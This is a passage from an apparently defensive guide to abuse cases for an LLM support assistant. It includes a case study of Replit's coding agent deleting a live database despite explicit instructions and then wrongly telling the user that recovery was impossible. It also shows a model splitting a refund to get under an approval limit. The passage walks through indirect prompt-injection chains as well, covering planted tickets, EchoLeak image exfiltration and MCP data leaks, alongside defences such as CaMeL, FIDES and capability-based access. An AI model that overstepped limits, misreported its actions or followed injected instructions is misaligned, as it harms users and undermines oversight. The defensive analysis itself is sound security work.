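| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | AC-04 |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | New: the reply contains an image link that carries private data to a stranger when the browser loads it |

The team could add three cases from the comparison, numbered from AC-09. One of them, Unbounded Consumption, is easy to overlook because each step looks legitimate. Even the $40 refund took nine operations, and Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one user request can turn into dozens or hundreds.

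AC-05, AC-07 and AC-08 have no obvious place in the table. Web shops faced forged approvals and double payments long before they used language models. A team that worked only from the LLM list would miss these three of its eight cases, each of which loses money.

MITRE ATLAS, a free catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is organised like MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue. Tactics are what an attacker wants to achieve at each stage, techniques are ways to achieve it, and case studies show how attackers or researchers combined them. The techniques cannot replace abuse cases, but a team can use the tactics to check whether an abuse case skips a stage. For AC-01, somebody has to plant the ticket, the search has to return it, the model has to follow its instructions, and the record has to leave the company. The business can interrupt the attack at any of these points.

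### The vote and the incident records

Earlier editions of OWASP's LLM list relied only on practitioners' votes. For the 2026 edition, the project leads also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. They built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, and 6,639 of the records had enough detail to sort. The leads gave the vote 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%, because they thought one noisy year of data should not overturn practitioners' judgement, Help Net Security reports.

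The practitioner vote matched the incident data on Sensitive Information Disclosure and largely matched it on Excessive Agency. The two differed sharply on Misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data. They also differed sharply on prompt injection, which practitioners ranked first but which raw incident counts would have left out of the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

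The weighting alone does not obviously explain why prompt injection stayed on top. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents, so a weighted average of the two ranks would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive Information Disclosure, if it was second in both, would score 2 and take first place. The project presumably combined something other than ranks, such as vote totals, where a wide enough lead could outweigh a poor incident score.

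OWASP's leads attribute the low count of successful prompt injection attacks in a public database to a "defense effect". They argue that teams work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks are recorded and the count understates the danger. This is plausible, and if it is right, the low count is no reason to relax those defenses.

The incident records cannot confirm OWASP's explanation, though, because they include only successful attacks. Suppose defences stop all but ten of 10,000 attempted prompt injections in one case, and half of 20 attempts in another. The records would show ten incidents in both cases. Without defences, there would be 10,000 in the first case and 20 in the second, so only the first fits OWASP's explanation.

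There are at least two other possible explanations for a low count. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in widely used products, so an attack on one company's own support assistant may never appear there. Prompt injection could also be a common cause of incidents that are filed under other labels. If AC-01 happened to a real business, a report might describe the leaked customer record in detail and barely mention the ticket that caused the leak, so a classifier could reasonably file it under Sensitive Information Disclosure.

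Better data could separate these explanations. If the defence effect is real, companies with weak defences should suffer more successful injections than similar companies with strong ones, and companies that log blocked attempts should record a large number of them. Researchers could test the labelling explanation by marking cause and result separately in a sample of the 6,639 records. OWASP would also need to apply the same reasoning to its other entries, since teams also spend money defending against supply chain attacks.

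Until somebody does this work, prompt injection's first place in the ranking rests mainly on practitioners' judgement. OWASP (2026) quotes Steve Wilson, who founded the list, as saying that the incident evidence sharpened how the project prioritises risk, which is a fair description of evidence that carries a quarter of the weight. The support team can take the ranking as a reason to look for injection cases. AC-01 is first on the feature's own list of abuse cases because of what a stranger with an ordinary account could do to another customer, and it would still be first if the public databases contained no prompt injection.

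## Prompt injection through tools and documents

In prompt injection, input text changes a model's behaviour against the developer's intent. The injection is direct when the user types the text, and indirect when someone else puts it in content the model reads while working for the user, such as a web page, an email, a tool's description or the result of a tool call. AC-01 is indirect because the person who plants the ticket, which gets a customer's record emailed to a stranger, never opens the chat in which it takes effect.

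### Jailbreaking and misunderstanding

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he coined "prompt injection" to describe the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one input. Many people now use the term for any trick on a model, including jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get past the safety rules trained into the model. Willison thinks this confusion is harmful because developers who take prompt injection to mean getting an embarrassing reply from a model, such as a recipe for napalm, conclude that it is the model vendor's problem and ignore it.

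*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes jailbreaking, where the attacker is the user, from prompt injection, where the attacker is a third party. That leaves no place for direct injection, which OpenAI defines as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions. It is more useful for application developers to ask whose rules an attack bypasses. A customer who gets the napalm recipe has bypassed the model maker's rules, while one who gets a late refund by imitating a developer's instruction has bypassed the business's. The underlying weakness may well be the same. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists indirect injection and jailbreaking as separate threats but traces both to "instruction boundary collapse", a failure to keep instructions apart from content.

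A model can misunderstand a request even when no hostile text is involved. For example, a customer asks for "the June charge" back, the account has two, and the model picks the wrong one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that even when all the data is trustworthy, models misread what users want and make unnecessary tool calls, and the consequences can resemble those of an attack. A filter that looks for hostile text misses these mistakes, but a check on the tool call can catch them as well as attacks.

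### From the planted ticket to the outgoing email

In AC-01, the attacker opens an ordinary account and files a ticket about being charged twice. The attacker addresses part of the ticket to the assistant instead of the staff, and then only has to wait for another customer to ask about a duplicate charge.

| Step | Condition it needs |
|---|---|
| The attacker files the ticket | Any customer can file one, and the business indexes tickets without reviewing them |
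| `search_docs` returns the ticket in another customer's chat | Search covers everyone's tickets, and this one resembles the question closely enough to rank among the best matches |
| The application server adds the ticket to the model's input | Nothing removes the planted instructions on the way |
| The model calls `get_customer` | None, since a refund request needs the record anyway |
| The model calls `send_email` with the stranger's address and the customer's record | The model follows the planted instructions, and the tool accepts any recipient |
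| The server passes the message to the mail service | The server does not compare the recipient with the address on the account |
| The stranger receives the record | Nobody reviews outgoing mail |

Only the call to `send_email` depends on how the model responds to the ticket. The other conditions result from decisions that the business made or neglected to make. The attack needs just one unusual call to a tool that the assistant uses in almost every refund. If the model ignores the ticket, the attacker gets another try when the next customer asks a billing question.

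The developers can enforce the business's rule about recipients by removing the recipient from the arguments of `send_email` and having the server supply the address on the customer's account. The planted ticket could then still influence the email's content, but not its destination.

### Why the flaw may be permanent

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a blog post by its technical director for platforms research. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that developers may never remove the flaw completely. The argument runs as follows:

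1. Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. In both, a system treats data as an instruction. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases, and a carelessly written program pastes whatever a visitor typed into the middle of a command. Even an innocent customer called O'Brien can break such a command, because SQL uses the apostrophe to mark where a piece of text ends.
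2. SQL injection has a proper fix, because a database engine handles commands and data in different ways. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command and the data separately, and the engine never interprets the data as a command, whatever it contains.
3. A language model has no such difference to enforce. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one.
4. Current defences detect injection attempts, train models to put instructions above data, or mark which text is data. All of them lay a distinction over a technology that does not contain it.
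5. It is therefore "very possible" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its greater authority on the outsider's behalf. He says a team should ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and use ordinary code to limit it. If the remaining risk is still too high, the task may not suit a language model. He also worries that prompt injection could repeat the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them, and it took a decade of breaches to bring safer defaults.

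The first three premises are hard to dispute, since even the markers between messages are only a learned convention. The conclusion is less secure, because a model with no built-in distinction could still learn one that is reliable enough for many purposes, though not guaranteed. A human support worker also reads instructions and tickets with the same eyes, and seldom emails a customer's record to a stranger because of a line in a ticket.

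This is the argument for training models to rank instructions by source, as OpenAI does, with tool results ranked last. However, developers can measure the effect of that training only against attacks somebody has tried, whereas a parameterised query also works on inputs nobody has thought of. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a model trained on attacks that beat its predecessors may still fail against unfamiliar ones, even in the same scenario. Google responded by training on a much wider range of attacks, which helps but cannot cover them all.

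A better reply is to accept David C's claim about models and put the separation in the surrounding code, which can enforce rules on every tool call just as a database engine enforces its rules on every command. He recommends such designs himself and cites the work that introduced CaMeL, the best known of them, so the two sides disagree less than the title of his post suggests. Even if the flaw remains in the model, the surrounding system can prevent harm from actions such as sending an email. This approach works much less well for text, because rules about tool calls can't make a summary true if the ticket being summarised contains lies.

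### Marking and filtering untrusted text

The easiest controls to add act on text before the model reads it. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted passages so that the model can recognise them. Sandwich prompting repeats the user's request after the untrusted passage. Filters, some of which are language models, look for planted instructions and remove them. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that these methods generally rely on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee.

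Early tests made defences such as spotlighting and sandwich prompting look stronger than they were. AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, chat and travel software, and 35 goals for an attacker. Its attack texts are fixed in advance, so they do not adapt to the defence being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested both defences on AgentDojo. The fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human testers also made 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwich prompting. The study covered twelve published defences, and Kurakin and colleagues describe success rates rising from nearly zero to over 90%.

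David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Willison similarly criticizes products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security.

The support team should probably mark tickets as customer text anyway, since this adds only a few tokens and makes an attack harder. An attacker who needs more attempts also leaves more traces, and David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, which may reveal someone still refining an attack. Marking should not be the only control for any abuse case.

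### Training models to resist

Model developers now publish prompt injection test results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model before release. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, to generate injections. Anthropic tests its models in several settings and reports results with and without additional safeguards around the model. The table gives results for 2026 models.

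| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | None in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface with extended thinking, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Browser, per attempt, with thinking on | 31.5%, or 0.5% with safeguards |
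| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Browser, 129 scenarios | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same Gray Swan benchmark | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August update) | OpenAI's own tests | About 0.05% for direct attacks, 3.77% for indirect ones |

VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, those for Opus 4.8. The browser result for Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the Gray Swan comparison comes from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). OpenAI's own results appear in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

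Resistance to prompt injection has clearly improved. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. But measured rates depend at least as much on the test as on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol looks far weaker on Gray Swan's benchmark than in OpenAI's own tests, partly because Gray Swan's figure allows 15 attempts while OpenAI's counts each attempt separately. Results for the older Claude Opus 4.5 vary even more. Attackers in a public competition succeeded in 0.5% of attempts. Anthropic reported a rate of 8.0% in its browser extension for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a set of "very strong" attacks chosen by Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt and 63% of the time within 100.

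The competition is the largest of these tests with a published design. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, recruited 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked.

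The concealment rule matters for AC-01 because the assistant can still confirm the refund politely after the stranger's email goes out. The customer then has no reason to complain, so the business cannot rely on its customers to report this kind of attack.

Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. A real attacker would usually know less, but the bound applies only to attackers about as skilled as the participants. Kurakin and colleagues report that recent Gemini models and some Claude models now fail on less than 1% of attacks reused from the competition. They also tested several Gemini and open-weight models against a group of cooperating AI agents, and models that had looked robust on public benchmarks were still compromised. Every target's resistance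 fell significantly as the attacker became more capable, so advances in models may strengthen attacks as well as defences.

That experiment measured only the effect of training, because the researchers switched off the protections that Google runs outside the Gemini models. The attacks also aimed at harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's task, because a model may refuse a harmful action for reasons other than resisting injection. Harmless calls are presumably easier to cause than theft. Testing them is still fairly realistic for AC-01, since an email from the support address looks normal.

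*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets from a model's input. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in application code, which examined each response before the user received it, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Checking for a known secret is easier than checking for a customer's address, which belongs in some replies and not in others. The support team would need code to check that any customer data in a reply belongs to the customer in the session. This takes more work but still does not depend on the model's judgement.

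### Removing one of three ingredients

Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, collect private data and pass it to the attacker. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails.

He based the rule on a long series of flaws in real products. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), made public in June 2025, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. An outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question from the employee, the instructions could make it put private data in the address of an image. The data left the company when the employee's software loaded the image, without the employee clicking on anything. The support assistant's replies could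 leak data in the same way.

A flaw in GitHub's official MCP server combined the three ingredients in a single tool. The tool could read public issues, which anyone can write, read private code, and create pull requests that exposed the code to outsiders. In another case that Willison describes, a web page with instructions in tiny type led Google's Antigravity programming tool to collect login credentials and send them out through a browser. Vendors fixed most of the flaws on Willison's list quickly, usually by blocking the route attackers used to send data out, without changing the model.

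Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It changes something or communicates with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should act only under supervision, such as human approval. Willison's version concerns data theft, but Meta's third property also covers actions like `issue_refund`, which can do harm even when no information leaves.

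The first version of the support assistant has all three properties. Without customer records, it could only answer general questions. If `search_docs` returned just the help articles and the customer's own tickets, it would no longer bring in strangers' text, but the assistant would still read the customer's message, and the business cannot trust every customer. The third property leaves the most room for restrictions. Meta allows email to trusted recipients, and the assistant's email meets that condition if the server supplies the customer's own address. Replies need similar restrictions, because a link or an image can also send data out. A refund returns to the original payment method, so a stranger gains nothing from it, but it still changes something. Under a strict reading of Meta's rule, a person would have to approve even small refunds, though the business may reasonably decide that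 approval is not worth the delay for a $40 refund.

Closing the outward channel gives a stronger guarantee than training because it works no matter what the model reads. But the guarantee depends on finding every channel, and Willison says there are almost limitless possible channels. Meta adds that the rule does not prevent ordinary mistakes, excessive permissions or misinformation in a reply, and that people sometimes approve warnings without reading them.

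### Fixing the plan before reading the data

Some designs let an agent keep all three ingredients and control how they combine. Willison proposed one in 2023, with a privileged model that plans the work and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, turns this into a working system. In the support assistant, it would handle a refund like this:

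1. The privileged model receives the customer's request and the definitions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that searches for the refund policy, gets the customer's record, finds the duplicate charge, refunds it and emails a confirmation to the address in the record.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, carries out each tool call and stores the result in a variable. The privileged model never reads these results.
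3. Where the program needs somebody to understand text, for instance to find the duplicate charge, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Before every tool call, it checks a policy that the developers wrote, for example that an email containing a customer's record may go only to that customer.

The planted ticket reaches only the quarantined model. It could cause that model to return the wrong charge, but it cannot add a line to the program, which is already written and contains nothing that emails a stranger. The policies deal with attacks on the data inside an otherwise valid plan. If the program took the recipient's address from a ticket, the interpreter would have a record of that source and could refuse to send the message. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that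 CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo.

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it does not protect the business from its customers. The Dishonest Customer who invents a promise made by phone would be the trusted party, so the server would still need to check the date of the charge.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested how CaMeL affects task completion and security in systems where one agent passes work to several specialised agents, each running CaMeL. They measured task completion on the 112 industrial maintenance tasks in AssetOpsBench that could be completed as written. To measure security, they adapted AgentDojo for multiple agents and ran 949 attacks against each model in each configuration.

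| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The completion rates have margins of error of roughly six to nine points, so the small drop for GPT-5.5 may be partly chance. On the adapted AgentDojo tasks, GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, from 86.6% to 73.2%, and CaMeL did not measurably improve security there, because none of the attacks had worked without it. This is a weak argument against CaMeL, since the researchers warn that stronger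 adaptive attacks might succeed, but it does show that a team can learn little about a structural defence from a benchmark its model already passes.

Most of the tasks failed because the privileged model commits to a plan before any model has read the data, and the task sometimes turns out to need another step. For example, a refund policy might require a different procedure for annual plans. An ordinary agent would read this and change its plan, but CaMeL can only follow branches already in its program. In other cases, an agent could not find the requested data and returned data for a nearby date or machine instead, and the program continued as if the data were correct.

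The few attacks that still succeeded exploited the handover between agents. One agent correctly treated a web page as untrusted but copied its text into a request to another agent, which accepted the request as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and no attack in the test got past it. Untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches runs, and the interpreter can lose track of a value's origin when the value depends on a branch that the program did not take. The support business would have to consider these handovers if it moved document search to a separate agent.

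FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. It labels every piece of data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is. When the agent reads a stranger's ticket, the whole conversation takes on the ticket's low trust level, and a policy then blocks actions such as emailing an outside address. To avoid blocking too much, FIDES can keep a result in a variable and have a quarantined model extract one narrowly defined item, such as a date or an amount.

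FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies, but practical attacks succeeded against every design tested, including FIDES, without them. The protection therefore depends on someone writing good policies. With policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, because hiding untrusted data left it free to do more. Its extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3% when the policies were off. Both models are now old, and AgentDojo's fixed attacks are weak evidence of how FIDES would perform against a determined attacker. But the security result is more durable than a low attack success rate for a model trained to resist attacks, because the policy check does not depend on how persuasive an attack is.

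A team can also borrow part of such a design. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes architectures for different situations, from tightly restricted agents to more flexible ones. AC-01 probably doesn't require full CaMeL for the support assistant. A refund nearly always takes the same four tool calls, so the developers can write the important rules by hand. The server supplies the email address, limits search to articles and the customer's own tickets, and removes links and images from replies unless they lead to the business's own pages. Staff still need to search everyone's tickets, and any assistant that helps them search will read the planted ticket.

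## Tool misuse and privilege escalation

AC-01 depends on a planted ticket, but the assistant can also do harm in a chat that contains no hostile text. A team can find such cases by checking every tool call for two problems. A call is tool misuse if it would cause harm even though the permissions allow it, and privilege escalation if it uses authority that the requester lacks.

| Tool call | Harmful? | Authority missing? |
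|---|---|---|
| Refund a duplicate $40 charge to the customer who paid it | No | No |
| Send that customer 300 copies of the confirmation | Yes | No |
| Fetch the record of another customer with the same surname | Yes | Yes |
| Show a customer an internal staff note that lists only the office hours | Hardly | Yes |

OWASP's agentic list has separate entries for tool misuse and for identity and privilege abuse. In Microsoft's summary, tool misuse happens through unsafe combinations of tools, ambiguous instructions or manipulated results, while identity and privilege abuse exploits delegated trust and inherited credentials. The two need different controls. A perfect permission check would stop the assistant from fetching the wrong record, but it would let all 300 emails through.

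### A deletion without an attacker

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It still ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

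The agent's deletion of Lemkin's database was tool misuse, not privilege escalation, because Lemkin was entitled to delete the database and the agent used access that came with his project. Nobody attacked Lemkin or the agent. Lemkin's ban on changes existed only as text in the model's input, so the agent's credentials still allowed deletion.

The agent later wrote that it had panicked. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model generates explanations of its conduct the same way it generates any other text. The agent's permissions are easier to reason about. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, an agent that ignores an instruction during development can destroy only test data.

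### AC-02: five refunds of $90

Suppose a customer has paid $450 for an annual plan and asks for all of it back. The model calls `issue_refund` for $450, but the application server rejects the call because refunds above $100 need approval. The customer then asks for $90 five times. Each call is below the limit, so the server pays all five, for a total of $450.

If the server's error message states the limit, the model has enough information to split the refund, and a model trained to complete tasks may well do so, even if the customer is honest and never thought of splitting it.

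Under the business's written rules, this is tool misuse, because the limit applies to each refund separately and every call respects it. But the business presumably wanted a member of staff to look before any customer received a large sum. To enforce that, the limit has to apply to the customer and a period of time. Let *P* be the total that the customer has received without approval in the past 30 days, and let *a* be the amount of the new refund. The server pays without approval only if

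*P* + *a* ≤ $100.

The first $90 refund passes because it brings the customer's total to $90. The second would bring the total to $180, so it goes to a member of staff. The customer can get at most $100 without approval in any 30 days, however many calls the model makes.

A model can return five tool calls at once. If the server checks all five before it records any payment, *P* is zero in every check and all five pass. The server therefore has to check the total and reserve the amount in one database transaction, so that each call waits for the previous one.

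A patient customer can still take $100 every 30 days, or about $1,200 a year, as long as there are charges to refund. Someone with three accounts has three limits, so the business might also count refunds by payment card. The limit also delays some honest customers, since someone owed refunds of $60 and $50 in one month now has to wait for staff.

### AC-03: somebody else's record

The tool `get_customer` takes one argument, a customer number. Suppose a customer whose number is 20417 types 20471 by mistake, and the model copies it into the call. The server queries the database under its service account, which has permission to read every record. The database returns a stranger's name, email address, plan and charges, and the model uses them to answer. A dishonest customer could get other people's records the same way by typing one number after another.

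Every check passed because the session was valid, the call matched the tool's schema, and the service account had permission to read the record. But no code compared the customer number with the session.

The simplest control is to remove the argument and have the server take the number from the session. An assistant for support staff would still need the argument, because staff handle many customers, so the server would check that the staff member is working on that customer's case. A database filter that returns only rows belonging to the customer the server specifies would add a second barrier in case a developer forgets the check in a later tool.

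A convenient test for such cases is whether an agent can fetch a record that the person it acts for could not open in the normal application. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, say it should not be able to, in September 2026 guidance reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*.

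### The confused deputy

AC-03 is a modern version of an old problem. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers who used its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a protected directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there.

The same directory held the company's billing file. A user who had no permission to change that file learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler was allowed to write in that directory, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

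Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse to write to every file in another directory, since users have good reasons to put output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but that was not the only sensitive file, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct until the operators gave the compiler its extra permission. The support team could make the same mistake by writing `get_customer` for staff, who may look up any customer they are helping, and later connecting it to the customer chat.

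According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its operators, but no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the command did not generalise well to resources other than files.

His remedy is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user who cannot write to the billing file has no capability for that file, so cannot pass one to the compiler. UT Austin's lecture slides, *The Confused Deputy*, show how this works on a modern operating system. A launcher program with limited authority opens the output file and passes the open file to the compiler, which never needs the file's name. Rajani, Garg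 and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different, so the remedy changes more than notation.

### When the deputy is a model

David C, who calls language models "inherently confusable", doubts that developers can repair them as they can a classical confused deputy.

Whether he is right about capabilities depends on how many the model holds. Hardy's remedy requires that the authority come with the request and that the deputy use that authority for that request. A compiler meets the second requirement because the line of code that writes debugging output always uses the user's capability. A model has no such line of code, so if it holds one capability for the customer's record and another for the staff search, a sentence in a ticket may lead it to use the staff search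 on a customer's behalf.

The remedy still works if the model never holds authority from two sources. The server would give the model only references to the current customer's record and charges. AC-03 then fails even if the model is confused, because none of the model's references leads to another customer. The server keeps the powerful service account, but the server is ordinary code, and its developers can make it choose the right authority every time. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) likewise recommends capabilities for AI agents.

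On an operating system, a program can't obtain an open file by guessing a number. A reference that passes through a model's input, however, is only text, which the model might repeat in an email. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore forbids servers to treat possession of a state handle as authentication. It recommends storing each handle with a user ID taken from a verified token, so that the server can reject the handle when anyone else presents it. A pure capability system would accept possession alone, but the extra check seems worthwhile when a model might disclose the handle.

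Capabilities, Hardy's remedy, prevent privilege escalation but not AC-02, because all five refunds use the customer's own authority over the customer's own charge. Tool misuse needs a different kind of limit.

David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. In a refund chat, the model may read both the customer's message and a stranger's ticket, so it should presumably keep only the privileges that both people have. The stranger isn't allowed to see the customer's record, so the model could no longer fetch it after reading the ticket. That would stop AC-01, but it would also stop any honest refund in which the search returned somebody else's ticket, which is a good reason to keep such tickets out of the results.

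### Four ways of passing authority

The server needs a credential to reach the database and the payment provider, and the type of credential determines how much a deceived assistant can do. Most alternatives to a service account use tokens, which are strings that one service issues and another accepts as proof of permission. A token can have an audience (the service it is for) and a scope (the kinds of action it allows).

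The Model Context Protocol's current rules appear in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

| Credential | What a deceived assistant can do | MCP specification of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Read every record and refund every charge, unless the server adds its own checks | Does not forbid it |
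| The customer's own token, forwarded | Anything the customer can do, at every service that accepts the token | Forbids an MCP server to pass on the token it received |
| Delegated token with a narrow scope | The allowed kinds of action for this customer, repeatedly, until the token expires | Requires a token issued for the particular server. Recommends minimal scopes and short lifetimes |
| Credential issued per task | One stated refund, once | Neither requires nor forbids it |

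A shared service account also obscures who requested an action. The payment provider's log lists the application server as the source of every refund request, regardless of which user made it. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) describes how agents that inherit credentials create such attribution gaps, which attackers can exploit to gain further privileges.

Forwarding the customer's token removes AC-03 if the database checks the token, because the customer has no right to other people's records. But if several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one of them can use the others. The receiving service may also assume that the token has already been checked, and its log may show the wrong sender. The Model Context Protocol gives these as reasons for its ban on forwarding tokens.

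A delegated token avoids most of this. The client must name the MCP server it wants the token for, and the server must reject tokens meant for anyone else. Both are mandatory when an MCP server uses the specification's authorisation scheme. The requirement to name the server dates from June 2025, but WorkOS (2026) reports that developers still widely omit both steps. Authorisation is optional in MCP. Servers that run on the same machine as the client and communicate directly with it should take their credentials from the local environment.

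The rules also do not prevent AC-03 behind an MCP server. If `get_customer` ran on an MCP server, the server would need a separate token to reach the database. The specification defines who must issue this token but does not require it to be limited to one customer. A server could follow every token rule and still use a service account that can read the whole database, subject only to a general duty to keep data from unauthorised parties.

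Scopes tend to grow during a task. When a token lacks a permission, the server can reply with the required scopes, and the client then requests a new token that covers both those and the earlier scopes. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, says long tasks may need additional privileges as new information becomes available. A chat that begins with permission to read charges and later gains permission to refund them keeps both, so an attacker who deceives the model late in the chat can do more than one who deceives it early.

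Issuing a separate credential for each task leaves an attacker the least to steal. To issue a refund, for example, the server shows the customer their recent charges, the customer picks one, and the server checks that the charge is theirs and less than 30 days old. The server then creates a single-use credential to refund $40 on that charge, which expires after five minutes. A deceived model could use the credential at the wrong moment but could not change the charge or the amount. This protection is lost if the server creates a credential for whatever charge and amount the model requests, so those details have to come from the customer's choice and the server's own records.

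### Fewer tools, narrower tools

OWASP's entry on excessive agency describes three kinds of excess. Excessive functionality means giving a model tools that the task does not need, or that do more than the task requires. Excessive permissions means giving those tools wider access to other systems than the task requires. Excessive autonomy means letting the model take significant actions without anyone confirming them. The Replit agent arguably had all three, since it could run destructive commands, it had access to live data, and nothing outside the model required Lemkin's consent.

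The first version of the support assistant does not do much better. `send_email` can write anything to anyone, the service account can read every record, and small refunds need no approval. The team can correct the functionality by replacing general tools with specific ones:

- `send_refund_confirmation` takes no arguments. The server supplies the recipient and fills in a template with the amount and date.
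- `refund_duplicate_charge` takes one of the customer's own charges. The server checks that a duplicate exists and works out the amount.

However, each narrow tool covers fewer situations. A customer who deserves $10 for an outage now has to wait for a person because no tool covers that case. The business can start with tools for the most common requests and add more as it learns what customers ask for, which is probably easier than removing a general tool that everyone relies on.

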